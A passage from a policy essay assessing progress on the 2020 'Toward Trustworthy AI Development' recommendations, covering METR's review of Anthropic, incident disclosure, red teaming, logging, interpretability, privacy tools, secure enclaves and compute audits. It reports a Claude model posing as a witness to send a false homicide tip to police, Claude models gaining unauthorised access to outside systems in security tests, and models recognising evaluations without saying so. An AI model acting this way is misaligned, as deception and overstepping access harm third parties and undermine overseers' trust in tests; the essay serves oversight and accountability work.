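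However, the claim remains hard for anyone except METR to check. METR's main analysis of the benchmark evidence it could publish estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa. The lowest figure would mean Anthropic had hardly accelerated at all. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence the public cannot see, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

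METR took some things on trust. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, METR's work seems to approach AAL-2 on a narrow question. METR saw a great deal of private information but could not have ruled out deliberate deception.

Readers of company accounts also rely on auditors who have seen records the readers have not. But auditors are bound by legal duties and professional rules on independence, while METR's position depends largely on its reputation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from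 a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models, and the November findings make it hard to argue that it simply protects Anthropic. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic chose to invite METR in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. If the companies do this, outsiders will see more, but still only with the companies' permission. The Illinois audits, by contrast, will be required by law.

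### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Incident sharing has a similar weakness, since the developer usually holds the only full record of what happened. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone with knowledge of the case. The tip was marked as spam.

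Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The story became public two days later.

Anthropic did what recommendation 4 asked for by telling the people affected and giving a public account, apparently without any legal duty to do so. Nobody was hurt, so the tip would probably not count as a "critical safety incident" in Illinois or California, but it fits the broader 2020 definition of an incident.

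The police could confirm that a tip had arrived, but they had no obvious way to tell that a machine had written it. They and the public depended on Anthropic to explain how it happened and for any assurance that there were no similar cases. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen the second problem in 2020.

More serious incidents at the same company show how hard it can be even for the developer to compile a complete list. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. These included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481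 million transcripts and reported no others of similar or worse severity.

The prospect of outside scrutiny therefore helped to correct the record even before METR had examined the material. But when Anthropic published that result on 9 September, the false tip was seven weeks old and still not public. The two disclosures are consistent if a false tip is less serious than breaking into a computer system, as it may well be. An outsider still has to accept Anthropic's view of which events were serious enough to mention.

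The UK AI Security Institute offers a partial alternative to relying on developers to disclose incidents. It reported an incident from its own testing of another model, Claude Mythos 5. This works only for incidents that happen while an outside body is testing the model.

### Company control of red teams and bounties

Developers also set the terms of most red teaming and bounties. A company can choose which model the testers attack and which faults earn a reward, then decide how much of the results to publish. A bounty for ways around a chatbot's safeguards, for example, will not produce evidence about how the company uses an unreleased model internally.

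Researchers who go beyond a company's terms may face legal trouble. Longpre and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that companies' policies on AI bounties and independent research were unclear and uneven. They argued that these policies suppress reports from outsiders, who may fear legal action even when they test a system responsibly. This may help explain why outside reporting scored so badly against the White House commitments.

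Companies do have reasons for keeping some control. Publishing a working attack before anyone has fixed the fault could help criminals, and a tester may need guidance from the people who built the system. Twitter's 2021 contest also showed that a company can set the rules and still receive unwelcome findings. But Twitter had released the model and code publicly, so entrants did not need its permission to publish what they found.

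*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and his co-authors, suggests ways to shift some of this control. It recommends safe harbours, or legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. It also recommends that auditors be able to choose their own measures and criteria, and to widen an investigation when something new comes up. Safe harbours would probably help most with products that researchers can already use, since they would not give anyone access to a model that the company keeps to itself.

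### From bias and privacy to catastrophic risk

The 2020 report emphasized bias and privacy, but the recent American laws focus on catastrophic risk. So a developer could pass the Illinois audit with a model that discriminates against job applicants.

The White House commitments mentioned harmful bias and privacy, but in some of their vaguest language. Companies promised to work on "advancing privacy", and Wang and colleagues asked what would count as doing so satisfactorily. They gave points for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did contradictory things elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers a wider range of risks than the Illinois law. Its four categories are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. These cover the theft of user data, and biased behaviour might count as unintended behaviour,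 though the summary does not name it.

One defence of the narrower laws is that a catastrophe would do far more damage than a biased product, and that legislators have limited time and political support. Another is that governments already apply older laws to AI, such as those on hiring discrimination and data protection. These are reasonable grounds for treating catastrophic risk separately, provided someone enforces the older laws.

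The change of emphasis has also made checking harder. People with ordinary access can often test for bias, as Twitter's users did with its image cropping. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a comparable test of how much an unreleased model is speeding up the company's research.

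## What became of the software and hardware recommendations

Recommendations 5 to 10 concerned the technical means of checking claims, from activity logs to computing power for academics. Engineers and governments have since acted on each of them, with uneven results. A user can now get strong evidence about how some cloud services handle private data. Outsiders still learn little about a developer's use of computing power or the inner workings of its unreleased models, because the tools for examining them require records or access that the developer controls.

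### Audit trails

In 2020, AI systems had no established equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that standards bodies specify what safety-critical systems should record at every stage, from problem definition to accident analysis. Many other industries, including nuclear power, already followed such a safety standard, IEC 61508.

The EU's AI Act makes part of the idea a legal requirement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI components in some medical devices. The logs must help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the logs must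 at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 21, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives regulators access to these logs on a reasoned request, subject to confidentiality. If a company claimed that two people confirm every face match its system makes, a regulator could ask for the logs and look for matches with only one name attached. Article 21 does not give researchers or the public this access.

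*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from poor delegation or oversight. In the face-matching example, even a complete log could include both reviewers' names without showing whether they looked at the photographs.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

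Two logging standards are in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from May, covers which events to log, how to store and protect the records, and how to keep reassessing what needs logging. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to VDE, a German engineering association, that standard would have providers link log entries to a system's design decisions and data flows, which would bring the logs closer to the full trail that Brundage and colleagues wanted. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that neither standard was final, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave companies less than six months before the first duties begin.

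The 2020 report also said the standards should be free. The German standards body, DIN, lists a 56-page draft of the international standard at €105.20 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

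The larger gap for frontier developers is that Article 12 covers only high-risk systems, so it would not help anyone check a company's statements about an unreleased general-purpose model. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. Frontier developers do keep extensive records, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts showed, but each company decides what to record.

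### Interpretability

In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* raised the concern that nobody could see why a model produced a given output, and that researchers did not agree on what would count as an explanation. Recommendation 6 called for interpretability research to support risk assessment and auditing. The paper also warned that a clear explanation could mislead people if it did not reflect what the model was computing.

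Developers now use interpretability tools to audit their own models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. A running language model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. The tool has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text description, and the other estimates the original numbers from that text alone. The researchers train the two together to bring the estimates as close as possible to the originals, so the text has to carry information about the model's state.

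In the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The training method does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, which is close to the danger described in the 2020 report, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

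The field has moved toward the practical focus of recommendation 6. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind was giving up on fully reverse-engineering models and turning to work it could test on current safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading their output.

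Outsiders with enough expertise and computing power can use these tools on any model whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with ready-made versions of the tool for popular open models. For a closed model, an auditor needs the developer to provide access to the model's internals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, observed in September 2026 that third-party evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces, which do not show activations.

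That is beginning to change. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

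*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders need to be present during development. Some of the worst failures could happen inside the developer long before release, and many risks depend on the developer's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims and publish the results. The proposal applies something very close to the 2020 definition of a verifiable claim to a developer's most sensitive work.

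Readers without access depend on what the developer reports. Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Claude Opus 5, scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score that high is meant to show that the model's internal recognition of a test shaped one of its choices. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders therefore know that the test results need some correction, but not how much.

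### Privacy-preserving machine learning

The 2020 report identified two problems with privacy techniques for machine learning. Most developers lacked the skill to use them, and nobody had common standards for judging new ones. It described three main approaches:

- In federated learning, many phones or organisations train a model together by sending updates to a central server, while the raw data stays where it is.
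- Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise, so that the results reveal patterns in a group but very little about any one person.
- Encrypted computation lets a computer train or run a model on data that remains encrypted throughout, at a considerable cost in speed and communication.

The report illustrates how the noise works with a survey in which each person secretly flips a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. If a share *p* of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. So if 40% say yes, the surveyor can estimate that the true share is 30%, but any individual can attribute their answer to the coin.

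The parameter ε measures the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. In the survey, someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

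Developers have partly met the request for shared tools and standards. Meta released Opacus, a free library for training models with differential privacy, in 2020, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims in 2025. Google has used federated learning for its phone keyboard, and in September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google reported that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which is a large disadvantage for a company competing at the frontier.

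A published value of ε makes a privacy claim precise, but users cannot confirm it by talking to the model. Someone has to inspect the training code and check that the company ran it. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" made a similar point in 2020 in its discussion of who would be able to scrutinise such mechanisms.

The same techniques could protect confidential information during an audit. The non-profit OpenMined ran a small pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which a secure enclave held both the model and the test questions, so the evaluator did not have to see the model's weights and the developer did not have to see the questions. The pilot showed that the method can work, but it did not check any claim about Claude because it used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in.

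### Secure hardware

A secure enclave protects data while a computer is using it, and remote attestation lets a distant user confirm which software is handling that data. Together they can answer one of the questions that opened the 2020 report, whether a translation service keeps its promise about confidential documents. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key inside each chip, where the company that runs the server should not be able to read it.
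2. When the server starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The user's device sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint together with its secret key, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as new.
4. The device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of software the company has published.
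5. If both match, the device encrypts the document so that only the enclave can read it.

The user now has evidence that only the published software will handle the document. Someone still has to read that software's code to check that it does not keep a copy.

In 2020, enclaves were available only on general-purpose chips. Researchers had run machine learning in them with small losses of speed and accuracy. In one test that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites, training an image classifier inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. But large models needed specialised AI chips, and adding an enclave to each new design would be expensive. The paper recommended that industry and academia develop security features for those chips.

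Industry added hardware security features to AI chips, mainly because cloud customers wanted to keep their data private. In 2022, Nvidia announced the H100, an AI chip that supports confidential computing (running software in a hardware-protected environment). In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. An Apple device sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in a public log. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect and has offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks.

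Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the strongest example in favor of the 2020 approach. Apple makes the specific promise that not even its own staff can read a user's request, and outsiders can examine much of the evidence without asking permission. They still have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple both designs the chips and runs the servers.

Researchers have broken some other systems. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys used for attestation on Intel and AMD processors, and showed that an attacker could use them to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing as well. A server with a stolen key can produce a valid-looking report that misstates what software it is running.

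The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally don't promise to defend against such attacks. That exclusion is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but it is much less reassuring to a user who wants to check the company that owns the data centre, because that company has physical access to every machine.

Attestation also covers a narrow range of claims. It could show that a cloud service is running the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one, or that the model on sale is the one an auditor tested, but not that the model is safe or fair.

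### Measuring training compute

In 2020 AI companies had no standard way to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Counting was complicated because chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, and because a project may build on a model that someone else has trained. In 2022 Meta published the logbook for its OPT-175B language model, including the hardware failures that had forced its engineers to restart the training at least 35 times. This came fairly close to the detailed account that recommendation 9 called for.

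Legislators have since written training-compute thresholds into law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which brings it under the Act's strictest rules for such models, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The American state laws use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Developers can also make a small model by training it to imitate a large one. In such cases, the EU includes the computing power used for the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

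Over the same period, leading developers stopped publishing how much compute they used for training. OpenAI reported about 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 in 2020, but withheld the number for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Meta, which was giving away its model weights, still published 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Anthropic now says compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish.

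An invented example shows what an auditor could do with the numbers. Suppose a developer says that its only large training project last year was a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, which it trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The model therefore needed about

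6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The developer's records also show that it reserved 20,000 chips for the project for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and in practice the developer gets about 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips could supply about

20,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

The difference is 2.6 × 10^25, or about 38 days of the whole cluster's work. That is enough to train a second model well above the EU threshold. Neither model would reach the threshold in the American laws, nor would the two combined.

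The auditor should not conclude that a second model exists. Several ordinary explanations are available, and each should leave records.

| Possible explanation | What the auditor could ask for |
|---|---|
| The chips ran at 23% of their maximum speed, not 40% | Performance logs from the training run |
| Hardware failures forced the developer to repeat work | Error logs and saved copies of the model, with dates |
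| Staff ran smaller experiments before the main run | The list of jobs submitted to the cluster |
| The developer used the chips for later training, such as reinforcement learning | Records of each later stage and the models it produced |
| Some of the chips were serving customers | Traffic and billing records |

If these explanations account for only half of the gap, the auditor can ask what explains the other half. The 2020 report suggested this use of compute accounting, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists compute allocation among the information auditors should see. But the company being audited supplies the records, so the auditor would need evidence from chip suppliers, cloud providers or electricity bills to notice a cluster missing from those records.

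The public cannot do even the first calculation for most leading models, because their developers do not publish the number of parameters or tokens. Regulators can learn more, because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power they used and give that documentation to the AI Office on request.

### Computing power for academics

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed public funding in recommendation 10 so that academics could reproduce companies' results, run large automated searches for faults and build open alternatives to commercial systems. It argued that company donations probably could not fill the gap in the long run, because such programmes depend on the donors' fortunes.

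The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024, relying partly on such donations from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A year earlier, a federal task force had estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre for the resource. The centre's budget of up to $35 million over five years would pay more for coordination than for chips.

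Britain has bought its own machines, including Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government has promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The EU has invested in "AI Factories", which offer time on public supercomputers. The European Commission puts the investment at €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. The main intended users include start-ups, smaller companies and researchers.

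Governments have increased funding substantially, as the authors recommended, but mostly to support science and domestic industry. The American pilot made safe and trustworthy AI one of its first priorities, alongside others such as health and the environment. Checking a particular company's claims is at most a small part of what these programmes do.

The scale is also far below what replication would take. If Isambard-AI's chips performed like those in the invented example, the entire machine would need about 190 days to train that model, leaving no time for other researchers. Testing a finished model takes much less computing power, so public computing is most useful for studying models whose weights anyone can download. Academics can use it to probe those models for bias, look for ways around their safeguards or apply the interpretability tools that Anthropic released. For a closed model,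 a larger computer lets them send more questions through the same public interface, but the company's terms of use still limit which questions they may ask.
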